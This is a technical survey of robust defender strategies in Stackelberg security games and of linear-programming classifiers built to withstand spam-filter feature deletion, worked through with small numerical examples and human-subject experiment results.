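A defender who expects repeated attacks might learn the attacker's gains by trying different policies and watching how he responds. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show that he can exploit this by always behaving as an attacker with different gains would, so that she learns the best policy against that attacker instead of the real one. They prove that his best deception makes her learn the policy that is optimal for her in the worst case, which she could have computed without any data.

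In the example, the attacker gains 2 from A and 8 from B but pretends to gain 10 and 4. The defender learns to guard A with probability 5/7. The attacker then keeps attacking B, which fits the pretence because a zero-sum attacker would be indifferent between the two targets. His real expected gain rises from 1.6 to 5.7, and the defender's loss rises from 0.8 to 2.86.

She can discourage this by committing in advance to how she will use what she learns. Suppose she announces that she will guard A with probability 0.70 instead of 5/7 whenever the attacker appears to be zero-sum. An attacker with gains of 10 and 4 would then strictly prefer A, so the pretender has to attack A too, where his real expected gain is only 0.6. Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best such rule when the defender has a list of possible attacker types. Their model assumes that the attacker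 always keeps up the pretence, even when a different attack would gain him more.

### What the attacker can see

In a zero-sum game the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns her probabilities, and against an attacker with gains of 2 and 8 she is better off if he learns them. The Stackelberg policy works because he sees that B is lightly guarded enough to be worth attacking. If he cannot see this, the two sides in effect move at the same time. In the only equilibrium she still guards A with probability 0.2, but he attacks A with probability 2/7, which makes the guard equally useful at either target. Her expected loss is then 2.86 instead of 0.8. Assuming full observation is therefore optimistic here, although it is cautious in a zero-sum game. A defender who doubts that anyone is watching gives up nothing in this example by using the worst-case policy.

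None of the policies in the table protects against an attacker with access to the duty roster, who attacks whichever target is unguarded, regardless of his gains. The expected loss is then 8.8 under the Stackelberg policy and 5.71 under the worst-case policy. The defender would do better to keep the guard at A permanently and lose 4.

Some attackers observe the defence, but with errors. Guards do not always follow the plan either, for example when a dog team has to leave its terminal for an urgent cargo inspection. Yin, Jain and colleagues handle both problems with a method called RECON in *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*. The actual coverage of each target may differ from the plan by up to α, and the coverage the attacker perceives may differ from the actual coverage by up to β. The defender plans for the most harmful combination of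 these errors.

With observation errors alone, A looks most attractive in the two-target example when the attacker underestimates its coverage by β and overestimates that of B by β. He then expects 2(1 − x + β) from A and 8(x − β) from B, and he prefers B if x is above 0.2 + β. The defender's loss is therefore 0.8 + 4β. An execution error adds twice as much to the loss as an observation error of the same size, because it distorts what the attacker sees and can also leave B with less protection than planned. With both kinds of error, x has to be just above 0.2 + α + β and the loss is 0.8 + 8α + 4β. If both can be as large as 5 percentage points, the defender loses 1.4.

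RECON finds the targets the attacker could prefer under some combination of execution and observation errors, and minimises the largest loss among them. The method needs binary variables because this set of targets depends on the policy. It gives the Stackelberg policy if there are no errors, and the worst-case policy if execution is perfect but observation can be arbitrarily wrong.

Yin and colleagues compared the methods on random games in which payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, with larger numbers better for the defender. With 80 targets and errors of up to 10 percentage points, RECON guaranteed an average of −0.7, compared with −4.1 for the worst-case policy and −8.0 for the Stackelberg policy. Even errors of 1 percentage point reduced the Stackelberg policy's payoff from 2.9 to −7.0. RECON was certain to come first because the test used the same worst case that it optimises. The size of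 its lead over the worst-case policy also depends on how the games were generated. The two sides' payoffs were independent, so the attacker often wanted targets the defender hardly valued. Knowing the attacker's payoffs helps the defender less if attackers mostly want the targets that defenders most want to protect.

On these games, the basic version of RECON took 3,948 seconds. Two techniques for finding good starting solutions reduced this to 52 and 22 seconds.

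Protection against one source of error does not carry over to another. The policy for gains of 1–3 and 6–10 guards A with a probability just above 1/3, and the slightest misperception can lead the attacker to choose A, at a loss of 6.67 to the defender. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) criticises earlier work for treating these uncertainties separately and combines them in one framework. It divides the defender's policies into regions within which the attacker has the same possible responses, and solves a simpler problem for each region. In the example, combining the ranges with observation errors of up to 5 percentage points raises x to just above 0.38 and increases the loss by only 0.2, to 1.53, but the defender has to anticipate the error. The worst-case policy protects against errors about the attacker's aims or perceptions without the defender having to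 anticipate them, although errors in execution increase its loss too.

### Risk measures

In all these models, the attacker's gain from an unguarded target is a fixed number, even if the defender does not know it. In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026), the gain also depends on conditions that neither player knows when choosing, and each player has its own attitude to that risk.

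Suppose that one site yields 1 to a poacher in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, that another yields the reverse, and that the seasons are equally likely. Dividing his effort equally gives him 0.5 in either case. Choosing one site gives 0.5 on average but may give nothing. Sinha's main example, entropic utility, values a random reward X at

−(1/θ) log(average of e^(−θX)),

where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 1 the single site is worth 0.38 to the poacher, and with θ = 5 only 0.14, so he prefers to divide his effort.

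The formula has an equivalent form that resembles planning against a stronger opponent. In this form, an opponent can change the probabilities of the seasons to lower the average reward, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Entropic utility is the lowest sum of average reward and penalty that the opponent can reach. When θ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the opponent barely changes the probabilities, and the value stays close to the true average. As θ grows, the penalty disappears and the value approaches the worst outcome. With a risk measure, a player can therefore plan for the average, the worst outcome or anything in between.

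This flexibility makes the defender's problem much harder. Since the attacker may strictly prefer a mixture of targets, she can no longer find her best policy by solving one LP for each target he might choose. Sinha proves that even finding a policy within a small fixed distance of the optimum is NP-hard. He gives an exact formulation and a faster gradient method, which improves the policy in small steps. The gradient method's accuracy is guaranteed only if it reaches the global optimum, and on these problems it may stop at a local one. With a limit of one hour per game, the two approaches did about equally well on small and medium games, and neither was consistently better on the largest.

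Under two technical conditions, which can hold for entropic utility, the attacker in this model always has exactly one best response, and it changes continuously with the defender's policy. A small error in the policy therefore cannot make him switch abruptly from B to A, as it does in the two-target example. In tests with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best patrols changed accordingly.

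The worst-case LP can also handle uncertain conditions if the defender sets each target's loss to the largest it could be in any season. Her certificate then holds for attackers with any attitude to risk, but it is calculated as if every target were always in its worst season.

### Whether better solvers make the linear programme unnecessary

The Stackelberg problem is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the solution of one optimisation problem appears in the constraints of another. Even writing such a problem in a form that a solver accepts used to require considerable expertise. Zhu and Boedecker automate this step in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (October 2026). Their Python package, BLVPY, lets a user state a bilevel problem in a few lines and replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions.

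Those conditions include one that the worst-case LP does not need. For each of the attacker's constraints, the product of the slack and the dual variable must be zero, so either the constraint holds with equality or its dual variable is zero. In a zero-sum game the defender's minimisation pushes the attacker's dual to its optimum, so she can leave this condition out. When the two sides have different aims, she would prefer him to choose badly, and without the condition the programme would allow this. The products of variables in the condition make the problem non-convex. BLVPY first allows them to be slightly above zero, solves the easier problem, and then tightens the limit step by step.

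The results are approximate, and the solver may stop at a local optimum. The attacker's problem must also be convex, which excludes an attacker who has to choose whole targets within a budget. If several choices are equally good for the attacker, the attacker is assumed to make the one best for the defender. Zhu and Boedecker do not claim a new solution method, and finding an exact solution remains NP-hard in general.

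Better solvers weaken one argument for the worst-case LP, that the alternative is too hard to compute, and make it easier to try richer models of the attacker. But in the two-target example, two small LPs already give the exact Stackelberg policy, x = 0.2, and it still loses 8 when the attacker's gain at A is 2.1. A better solver would find this policy faster, but the defender still wouldn't know whether the gain is 2 or 2.1.

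The defender can use both approaches together. The certified loss of any policy that a bilevel solver returns is the largest v_i(1 − x_i), which takes almost no time to compute. She can also cap that loss in advance by requiring v_i(1 − x_i) to be at most c for every target while she optimises against the attacker she expects. These constraints are linear, so the problem for each attacker response remains an LP. In the example, a cap of 5 gives x = 1/2 and an expected loss of 2. Lowering the cap by one unit adds 0.4 to the expected loss, until the cap reaches 2.86 and only the worst-case policy satisfies it.

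## Tests against human attackers

Most of the policies so far are designed for an attacker who always finds his best target, but people often make mistakes. In the example with gains of 2 and 8, someone might misjudge the odds and choose A, and under the Stackelberg policy the defender would then lose 8 instead of 0.8. Under the worst-case policy, his mistakes don't increase her loss, but she loses 2.86 even to an attacker who makes none. To find out which policies keep the defender's losses lowest in practice, researchers have paid people to play the attacker.

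### Limiting the damage from mistakes

An early method called COBRA protects the defender against any mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by no more than a fixed amount, but not against mistakes even slightly larger. If that amount is 1 point, the defender sets x just above 0.3. Choosing A then lowers the attacker's payoff by slightly more than 1 point, so the plan doesn't protect against that choice, and she loses 7 instead of 1.2 if he makes it.

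In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues replace the cut-off with a method called MATCH, which lets the defender's extra loss grow only in proportion to what the attacker gives up by not attacking his best target. Let L_i = v_i(1 − x_i) be the defender's expected loss at target i and G_i = u_i(1 − x_i) the attacker's expected gain there. MATCH works in three steps.

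1. Guess the attacker's best target, q, and require G_q ≥ G_j for every other target j.
2. Minimise t subject to L_j − t ≤ β(G_q − G_j) for every target j, including q, together with the usual limits on x.
3. Repeat for each possible q and keep the policy with the lowest t.

For j = q, the constraint in step 2 reduces to t ≥ L_q, so t is at least the defender's loss if the attacker makes no mistake. For any other target, the right-hand side is β times what he gives up by attacking that target instead of q. With β = 1, a mistake that costs him 3 points can raise her loss to at most 3 above t. If another target is as attractive to him as q, the right-hand side is zero, and her loss cannot exceed t whichever of the two he attacks.

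Each guess requires one LP, as with the Stackelberg policy. Pita and colleagues combine the guesses in a mixed-integer programme. With β = 0, the constraints become t ≥ L_j for every j, which gives the worst-case LP. As β grows, the solution approaches the Stackelberg policy.

In the example, q is B and the constraint for A is 10(1 − x) − t ≤ β(10x − 2). With β = 1, the solution is x = 1/2 and t = 2. An attacker who chooses A by mistake gains 1 instead of 4, and the defender loses 5 instead of 2. With β = 2, x falls to 0.41 and t to 1.65.

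### Predicting the mistakes

The rival approach is to predict which mistakes people make and how often. In the quantal response model, the attacker chooses target i with probability

e^(λG_i) / Σ e^(λG_j).

The attacker is more likely to choose a better target than a worse one, so a large mistake is less likely than a small one. With λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

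The defender then minimises her average loss over the attacker's predicted choices. This method is called BRQR, and *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes the line of work it belongs to. This optimisation problem is neither linear nor convex, because the coverage probabilities appear inside the exponentials, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

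With λ = 0.76, a value estimated in earlier experiments, the best policy in the two-target example is x = 0.475. The attacker then chooses A 11 per cent of the time, and the defender loses 2.27 on average. MATCH with β = 1 loses 2.28 to the same attacker, although it uses no estimate of λ. The Stackelberg policy loses 4.40 because it makes A and B equally attractive, so the attacker chooses each half the time.

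### The first large comparison

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant chose one of eight gates, three of which had a guard. Before choosing, participants saw both sides' payoffs and the probability of a guard at each gate. They received $1.50 for taking part, plus or minus 15 cents for every point won or lost in a small sample of their games. Two extra games had an obviously best gate, and Pita and colleagues discarded the results of anyone who missed it.

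In all, 363 people played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. Four sets came from earlier research. Pita and colleagues selected the other 100 from 1,000 random games in which the two sides' interests ranged from almost opposite to unrelated. Their selection covers the full range of differences between the two policies, so games in which the policies differ greatly appear more often than they would in a random sample.

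To compare average losses, they used a bootstrap-t test, which resamples the data to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. At the 5 per cent level, MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 new games and BRQR in six, with no significant difference in the other 52. A hundred such tests would produce about five significant results by chance even if the policies were equally good, so chance may explain some of BRQR's six wins, but it cannot explain MATCH's 42. MATCH also did significantly better in two of the four older games, with no significant difference in the other two.

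The quantal response model fitted the participants' choices poorly. In 83 of the 100 games, a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that these choices came from the predicted distribution. Even among the 17 games where the test did not reject it, BRQR won only three.

A badly chosen λ could explain such results. Pita and colleagues therefore estimated λ separately for 15 of the games that MATCH had won, and 41 participants played them again. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH, still with β = 1 and no tuning, won eight games, and the other seven showed no significant difference. A bad λ is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of its wins. But because MATCH had already won all 15 games, the rerun does not show how often it would beat a well-fitted model in general.

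None of these games included the pure worst-case policy. The experiment therefore supports moderate caution (β = 1), but does not show whether full caution (β = 0) would also have beaten BRQR.

### A better model of the attacker

After this result it was unclear whether modelling attackers had any value. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues suggested in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (2013) that the weak point was the assumption that people compare targets by expected value. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities for eight gates takes effort, and a person may just look for a large reward and few guards.

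Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, built this idea into a model called SUQR. It keeps the quantal response formula but replaces λG_i with a weighted sum:

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the penalty is a negative number. The weights come from 33 people's choices in ten games. They imply that ten percentage points more coverage put an attacker off as much as a reward that is 2.7 points smaller. The model's predictions were consistent with participants' choices in 51 per cent of 100 test games, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

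The models give the following average losses in the two-target example. The SU-BRQR policy minimises the average loss against an attacker who follows SUQR.

| Policy | Probability of guarding A | Perfect attacker | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | SUQR attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.40 | 7.82 |
| BRQR | 0.475 | 1.90 | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
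| SU-BRQR | 0.52 | 2.08 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| Worst case | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The SUQR attacker is so wary of guards that under the Stackelberg policy he almost always chooses the lightly guarded A, although B offers the same expected gain. Against either model, the defender loses about 0.6 more with the worst-case policy than with the best policy. MATCH avoids nearly all of this extra loss without a behavioural model, but it relies on correct values for the attacker's gains. If the gains were really 10 and 4, he would attack A and the defender using MATCH would lose 5.

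Nguyen and colleagues then compared SU-BRQR with MATCH in 22 games. They tested online workers and 27 security experts, all current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. A larger version of the game had 24 targets and nine guards.

| Attackers and game | SU-BRQR significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better | Games with lower average loss for SU-BRQR |
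|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 | 18 |

The fitted model did best with the kinds of people and games its data came from. Against the experts, it had the lower average loss in only half the games. It also had fewer significant wins, which may be partly because there were 27 participants instead of at least 45, but the smaller sample does not explain the even split in average losses. In the larger game, new weights estimated from 388 choices restored most of the model's advantage.

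MATCH also improved when it used the same data. Nguyen and colleagues used the SUQR weights to measure what the attacker gives up, and chose β by simulating SUQR attackers. Against this version of MATCH, SU-BRQR won only five of the 22 games and lost three.

The experts were closer to perfect rationality than the workers (an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77) but still far from it. Against the experts, SU-BRQR had a lower average loss than the Stackelberg policy in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19.

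### Learning from repeated attacks

With a good model of the attacker, the defender need not protect targets against mistakes that people rarely make. But she first needs data to build the model, and the attacks that provide it do damage. *A Game of Thrones*, by Kar, Fang and colleagues, measured this damage in a poaching game with five rounds over several weeks. Participants placed a snare in one of 25 cells of a wildlife park, and nine rangers each protected one cell. An average of 38 people per policy completed all five rounds and earned about $7.60 each.

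Every group faced the worst-case policy in the first round because Kar and colleagues had no data yet. One group continued to face it, while the others faced policies based on models that the researchers refitted after each round.

In the second round, every existing model did significantly worse than the worst-case policy. On one park layout, the defender lost 5.26 points with a version of SUQR and 0.18 with the worst-case policy. The SUQR version later did better than the worst-case policy, but even on the layout where it recovered fastest, its cumulative score was not ahead until the fifth round. The other existing models, including one that optimised against the worst of all its fitted attackers, had not made up their early losses by then. The model behind an early version of PAWS, a system for planning real ranger patrols, performed worst throughout.

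The first round had shown participants only a few combinations of animals and guards. More participants would not have helped, because they would all have reacted to the same combinations. When Kar and colleagues fitted plain SUQR to these data, the weight on coverage was positive, as if guards attracted poachers. The worst-case policy probably contributed to this result. It puts more guards where there are more animals, so fitting a model to its data can easily attribute the pull of the animals to the guards. Kar and colleagues prove that the best reply to an attacker with a positive weight on coverage is to guard the same cells every time, which leaves the others permanently open.

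Kar and colleagues attribute the positive weight to how people perceive probabilities, and add a curve for this to the model. In one fit, attackers treated coverage of 25 per cent as about 17 per cent and coverage of 75 per cent as about 87 per cent. Prospect theory, a standard account of decisions under risk, predicts the opposite, that small probabilities look larger than they are. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports results that contradict prospect theory on this point.

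Participants adapted to the results of their own attacks. After a success, 75 per cent attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 per cent after a failure. A model that uses data on where people attacked but not on whether they succeeded will not capture this difference.

Kar and colleagues' model, SHARP, includes both the probability curve and the effect of past results. It gives past results a quarter of their full weight after the first round and increases the weight as the rounds go on. From the second round on, SHARP did significantly better than all the other policies. It did worse without the reduced weight on early data, so part of its success came from caution about what the defender had learned. Its advantage over the worst-case policy could still be small. In the second round on the layout described above, SHARP lost 0.10 and the worst-case policy lost 0.18.

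Kar and colleagues developed some of SHARP's features after seeing results from their first experiments, so their tests on two additional, randomly generated layouts are more convincing than those experiments. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extends the study to wildlife security experts in Indonesia, and the results again favour SHARP.

The poaching game hardly tested whether attackers would deliberately mislead the defender, which is different from adapting to success. An attacker who hides his aims can make a learning defender adopt the worst-case policy, as the example with false gains of 10 and 4 showed. But the defender in the game learned from about 40 people at once, so no participant could gain much by giving up points in one round to influence her next policy. A single organised group that carries out most of the attacks would have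 more reason to mislead her.

### Allowing for errors in the model

A defender with little data can also use a behavioural model without trusting it completely. In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe give each target a positive weight F_i that falls as the target's coverage rises, and the attacker chooses target i with probability F_i/ΣF_j. Quantal response is the special case F_i = e^(λG_i). The defender knows only that F_i lies between ℓ_i and h_i, and prepares for the most harmful combination of weights within these limits.

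For a fixed defence, finding that combination looks like a nonlinear problem because of the fractions. Let y_i be the probability of an attack on target i, and let z be 1/ΣF_j. The problem then becomes

maximise Σ L_i y_i subject to Σ y_i = 1 and ℓ_i z ≤ y_i ≤ h_i z for every i,

which is an LP in y and z. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe replace it with its dual and merge the dual with the defender's own minimisation, as in the four-step recipe at the start. The merged problem is still not an LP, because ℓ_i and h_i depend on the coverage probabilities. They solve it approximately with a binary search and a series of mixed-integer programmes in which short straight segments replace the curves.

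Suppose that in the two-target example each weight might be half or twice its value under quantal response with λ = 0.76. The odds of an attack on A could then be four times as high as predicted. With BRQR's policy, x = 0.475, the defender could lose up to 3.01, compared with 2.86 under the worst-case policy. The best policy within these limits is x = 0.60, with a loss of at most 2.66. Wider limits move x towards 5/7, and if the weights could take any positive values, the worst-case policy would be optimal. How cautious the defender is therefore depends on how much they know about the attacker's behaviour. The two-page paper sets out the method but reports no experiments, so it does not show how wide the limits should be for real people.

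### Insurance against a misjudged attacker

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) describes quantal response as insurance. The defender plans for a quantal attacker even though the real one may behave differently. In the model, she places decoys at random in a computer network, and the attacker chooses one machine to attack. The networks have 8 or 16 machines, and real software flaws and standard severity scores determine the payoffs.

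Most of the benefit comes from ties between targets. The Stackelberg policy assumes that the attacker breaks these ties in the defender's favour, but Rahman and colleagues prove that a quantal attacker divides his attacks equally among the tied targets, however large λ is.

A tiny change to the policy helps little against such an attacker. At x = 0.21 in the two-target example, he still chooses A 48 per cent of the time if λ is 0.76, and the defender loses 4.24, hardly less than the 4.40 at x = 0.20. To make him reliably choose B, she has to change x enough that the difference between his gains from the two targets is large compared with 1/λ.

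Rahman and colleagues varied both the λ that the defender assumed and the attacker's true λ. The quantal policy did better than the Stackelberg policy in all 144 combinations across four games. In their main game, it reduced a loss of about 77 by between 0.03 and 0.49 points, or less than 1 per cent. In another game, where the tied targets differed much more in the damage they caused, the Stackelberg policy's predicted loss was about 63 but its actual loss was about 80. The gains of 46 to 175 per cent in the paper's abstract come from a further test that rescaled the payoffs for each of 25 configurations, so they are not comparable with the main game's results.

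A policy planned for λ = 2 also did better than the Stackelberg policy, by up to 1.08 points, against 12 of 18 simulated attackers who did not follow the quantal formula. The two policies effectively tied against two attackers. The λ = 2 policy did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who always or usually chose the single best target.

All 18 simulated attackers valued the machines as the defender assumed, so these tests cover errors about how the attacker chooses, not about what he wants. Rahman and colleagues also included a policy they called maximin, but it accounts only for the worst value of λ from a list. They did not test the worst-case policy from the earlier examples.

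### What paid volunteers can show

The experiments with people give strong evidence against the assumption that attackers always choose their best target. Participants had a clear table of payoffs, exact probabilities, unlimited time in the eight-gate games and money at stake, yet they did not reliably choose the best target. Real attackers usually have less information, so there is little reason to expect perfect responses from them. The results with intelligence experts make it harder to dismiss the mistakes as carelessness among online workers.

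Experiments with volunteers provide only limited evidence of how often real attackers make particular mistakes. A participant risked a few cents and chose within minutes, whereas a terrorist group may prepare for months and discuss its choice of target. Training and preparation may make the group's choices more consistent, while fear or ideology may influence them in ways that payoff tables leave out. The weights estimated from one group of volunteers worked less well for another group in the same game, and the difference between volunteers and real attackers is probably larger.

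The design also favoured policies that use the attacker's gains, because the researchers set those gains and gave both sides the correct numbers. MATCH, BRQR, SUQR and SHARP all depend on these numbers, which the defender has to estimate outside a laboratory. The worst-case policy does not need them, but the experiments did not measure this advantage. They also compared average losses over dozens of participants, whereas the worst-case policy is meant to limit the loss from a single attack. A port authority that could not recover from one successful attack might reasonably choose a policy with a worse average loss.

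Records of real attacks avoid some of these problems. *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation* (Kar, 2017) tested a model called INTERCEPT on several years of patrol records from Uganda and then in the field with rangers. Poaching is common enough to supply such data, unlike attacks on airports, but the records include only the snares that rangers find.

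## Classifiers whose inputs an attacker can alter

Spammers also adapt to a defence they can observe. A spammer can send test messages to his own account, see which ones the filter stops, and reword those. The defender here commits to a classifier, a rule for sorting inputs into classes, and the attacker then alters an input so that the classifier misclassifies it. To plan for a stronger attacker, the defender trains the classifier to withstand even alterations that no real attacker could make.

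### Deleting features from an e-mail

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, describe each e-mail by a list of numbers, its features, such as how often certain words occur. Let x_j be feature j and w_j the weight the classifier gives it. The classifier adds up all the w_j x_j and a constant b, and the sign of the total decides the class. If y is the correct class, written as +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the classifier is right when the score

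y(b + Σ w_j x_j)

is positive. Feature j contributes s_j = y w_j x_j to this score.

The attacker knows the weights and can delete features by setting them to zero, choosing different ones for each e-mail. Each feature j has an importance v_j, and the total importance of the features he deletes may be at most N. For a given classifier, he faces the same knapsack problem as the attacker with a budget for several targets. Deleting feature j uses v_j of the budget N and does damage s_j.

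Suppose three features contribute 5, 3 and 3 to the score, their values are 3, 2 and 2, and N is 4. With b = 0, the unaltered e-mail scores 11. The attacker can delete feature 1, which leaves 6, or features 2 and 3, which leaves 5, the lowest score possible. An attacker who can delete fractions of features can lower the score to 4.5 by deleting feature 1 and half of feature 2.

That difference matters when the score is close to zero. If the constant lowers the score by 4.8, the worst real deletion leaves a score of 0.2, and the classifier is still right. The imagined attacker lowers it to −0.3, so the relaxed calculation counts this e-mail as one the attacker can get past the filter.

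### From exponentially many constraints to a small programme

The defender has m training e-mails with known classes. Let J be the set of features the attacker leaves in place, V(J) their total value, and P the total value of all features minus N, which is the least he has to leave. Dekel and colleagues choose the weights by solving

minimise (1/m) Σ ξ_i
subject to y_i(b + Σ_{j in J} w_j x_ij) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ_i for every e-mail i and every permitted J,
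ξ_i ≥ 0 and −C ≤ w_j ≤ C.

The required score V(J)/P is 1 if the attacker deletes as much as he can, and higher if he deletes less. The variable ξ_i measures how far e-mail i falls short of the requirement. It is at least 1 whenever some permitted deletion makes the classifier wrong, so the average ξ_i is at least the share of training e-mails on which the attacker can cause a mistake.

This is an LP, but it has far too many constraints to write out. The spam data that Dekel and colleagues use have 57 features. If each feature has value 1 and N is 5, there are more than four million constraints for every e-mail.

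To shorten it, let τ_j be 1 if the attacker leaves feature j in place and 0 if he deletes it. All the constraints for e-mail i hold if −ξ_i is no larger than the result of

minimise y_i b + Σ τ_j(y_i w_j x_ij − v_j/P) subject to Σ v_jτ_j ≥ P.

Allowing each τ_j to be a fraction between 0 and 1 makes this an LP. Here the attacker minimises a score, so his dual is a maximisation, which suits a defender who wants the score to be high. Merging the duals for all e-mails with her own problem gives

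minimise (1/m) Σ ξ_i
subject to Pλ_i − Σ_j α_ij + y_i b ≥ −ξ_i for every i,
y_i w_j x_ij − v_j/P ≥ λ_i v_j − α_ij for every i and j,
λ_i, α_ij and ξ_i non-negative, and −C ≤ w_j ≤ C.

The numbers of variables and constraints both grow in proportion to mn, where n is the number of features. The full spam data set of 4,601 e-mails gives about 270,000 variables.

In the three-feature example, the dual can also be solved by hand if the required margin is left out. The solution assigns 1.5 to each unit of value deleted, plus 0.5 for feature 1, which the attacker deletes in full. The imagined attacker can therefore remove at most 4 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 6.5 from the score of 11.

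### What the theorem guarantees

Dekel and colleagues compare the small programme with the long one in their Theorem 1. The weights from the small programme satisfy the long one's constraints with the same ξ's, so the small programme never understates the loss. If every v_j is 0 or 1, the two have the same optimal value. Otherwise the small programme's optimal value is at most C higher, provided ‖x_i‖ ≤ 1 for every training e-mail, which keeps each feature between −1 and 1.

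The bound of C holds because this attacker, like the one with a budget for several targets, never needs to partially delete more than one feature. If he has to leave that feature in place, the score rises by at most the feature's whole contribution, which cannot exceed C because no weight exceeds C.

The exactness result also requires N to be a whole number, a condition that the theorem omits but the lemma behind it includes. As with attacks of equal cost, the defender can round N down before solving the programme.

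Whether C is a small error depends on how many features contribute to the score. A ξ of 1 corresponds to one mistake, so with C = 1 the bound would allow the programme to overstate the loss by one mistake per e-mail. But if 50 features of size 1 remain after the worst deletion and all indicate the correct class, weights of 0.02 are enough for a score of 1, and the bound is then also 0.02.

The limit on the weights also makes the classifier harder to attack. Many training methods, including the standard support vector machine (SVM), can put a large weight on one very informative feature and small weights on the rest. An attacker then needs to delete only that feature. A low C prevents any single feature from dominating the classifier's decision.

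So far the certificate covers only the training e-mails. Dekel and colleagues extend it to new ones with a statistical bound, which assumes that new e-mails come from the same source as the training set before the attacker alters them. In the simplest case, b is 0, every feature lies between −1 and 1, and every training e-mail reaches its required score. With probability 1 − δ, the attacker can then cause a mistake on at most a share

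2(ln(m/δ) + Σ ln(4PC/v_j))/(m − 1)

of new e-mails, where any negative logarithm in the sum counts as zero. With 10,000 training e-mails, 57 features of value 1, N = 7, C = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this share is 3.7 per cent.

### Experiments with deleted features

Dekel and colleagues first tested the classifiers on artificial data in which two features were exact copies of the correct label. The other 20 features could predict it only about 80 per cent of the time, because the researchers had flipped each label with probability 0.2. Each perfect feature had a value of 10, and each of the others had a value of 1. Neither the SVM nor the LP classifier made any mistakes when one perfect feature was deleted. When both were deleted, the SVM was wrong 47.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, because it had put almost all its weight on them. The LP classifier, trained with N = 20, was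 wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the best possible result.

They then tested the methods on four public data sets: tumour measurements, e-mails and two collections of handwritten digits. In half the tests the attacker deleted features, and in the other half he replaced them with random noise. The LP and a faster method from the same paper did significantly better than the SVM in every case except noise in the tumour data, where all methods did equally well. Both did significantly better than the best earlier robust method on the digits, but no better on the tumour data or the e-mails. Dekel and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among neighbouring pixels, which carry much of the same information, so a classifier can spread its weight over them. It has less scope to do this with 57 word counts.

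An earlier version, in Dekel and Shamir's *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (2008), had reported a clear advantage over a previous robust method on e-mails too. That test used only 50 training examples and deleted features at random.

The attacker in the main tests was weaker than the one assumed in the LP. He ranked features by contribution per unit of value and deleted each one in turn if the limit still allowed it. In the three-feature example, he would delete feature 1, after which neither of the others would fit within the limit. This would leave a score of 6, although the most damaging deletion leaves 5. When feature values differ, the measured error rates can therefore be lower than those a better attacker would cause.

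The feature values are a strong assumption. Dekel and colleagues set them by how much information each feature carries about the class, so deleting an informative pixel uses up more of the attacker's limit. When they gave every pixel in one of the digit collections the same value, the attacker severely reduced the accuracy of all the classifiers, even with a small N. For images, a better sensor might protect the important pixels. But a spammer can probably remove an informative word as easily as any other, and the certificate does not hold if deletions are easier for him than the model assumes.

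The LP also took a lot of time and memory to solve. A customised solver reduced the time to O(mn²), but the larger digit collection still required a server with 16 gigabytes of memory. The faster method goes through the examples one at a time and adjusts the weights after each shortfall. It needs very little memory, and it did somewhat better than the LP against noise and somewhat worse against deletion.

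### Attackers who add or replace

A spammer can add words typical of legitimate mail as well as delete words. Setting features to zero covers only the deletions, so it is not a relaxation of everything he does, and a classifier trained only against deletions has no guarantee against added words.

Dekel and colleagues extend the guarantee to features replaced by random noise with mean zero. If the attacker picks N features of value 1 and noise between −1 and 1 replaces them, a margin of C√(2N ln(1/ε)) on the remaining features limits the additional error rate to ε. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, the margin is 13.6C. The 2008 version gives half this margin, which is too small. An attacker who chose the replacement values could lower the score by up to 20C, in addition to removing the features' original contribution.

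When each feature only records whether a word is present, the LP can cover additions just as it covers deletions. Flipping x_j between 0 and 1 lowers the score by y w_j(2x_j − 1). This is linear in the weights, so the defender can use it in place of s_j and derive the dual as before.

*Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani, 2013) applies this attacker model to linked objects, such as web pages or blogs. The classifier labels all the objects together and favours giving linked ones the same label. The attacker can change up to D features across the whole network but cannot change the links.

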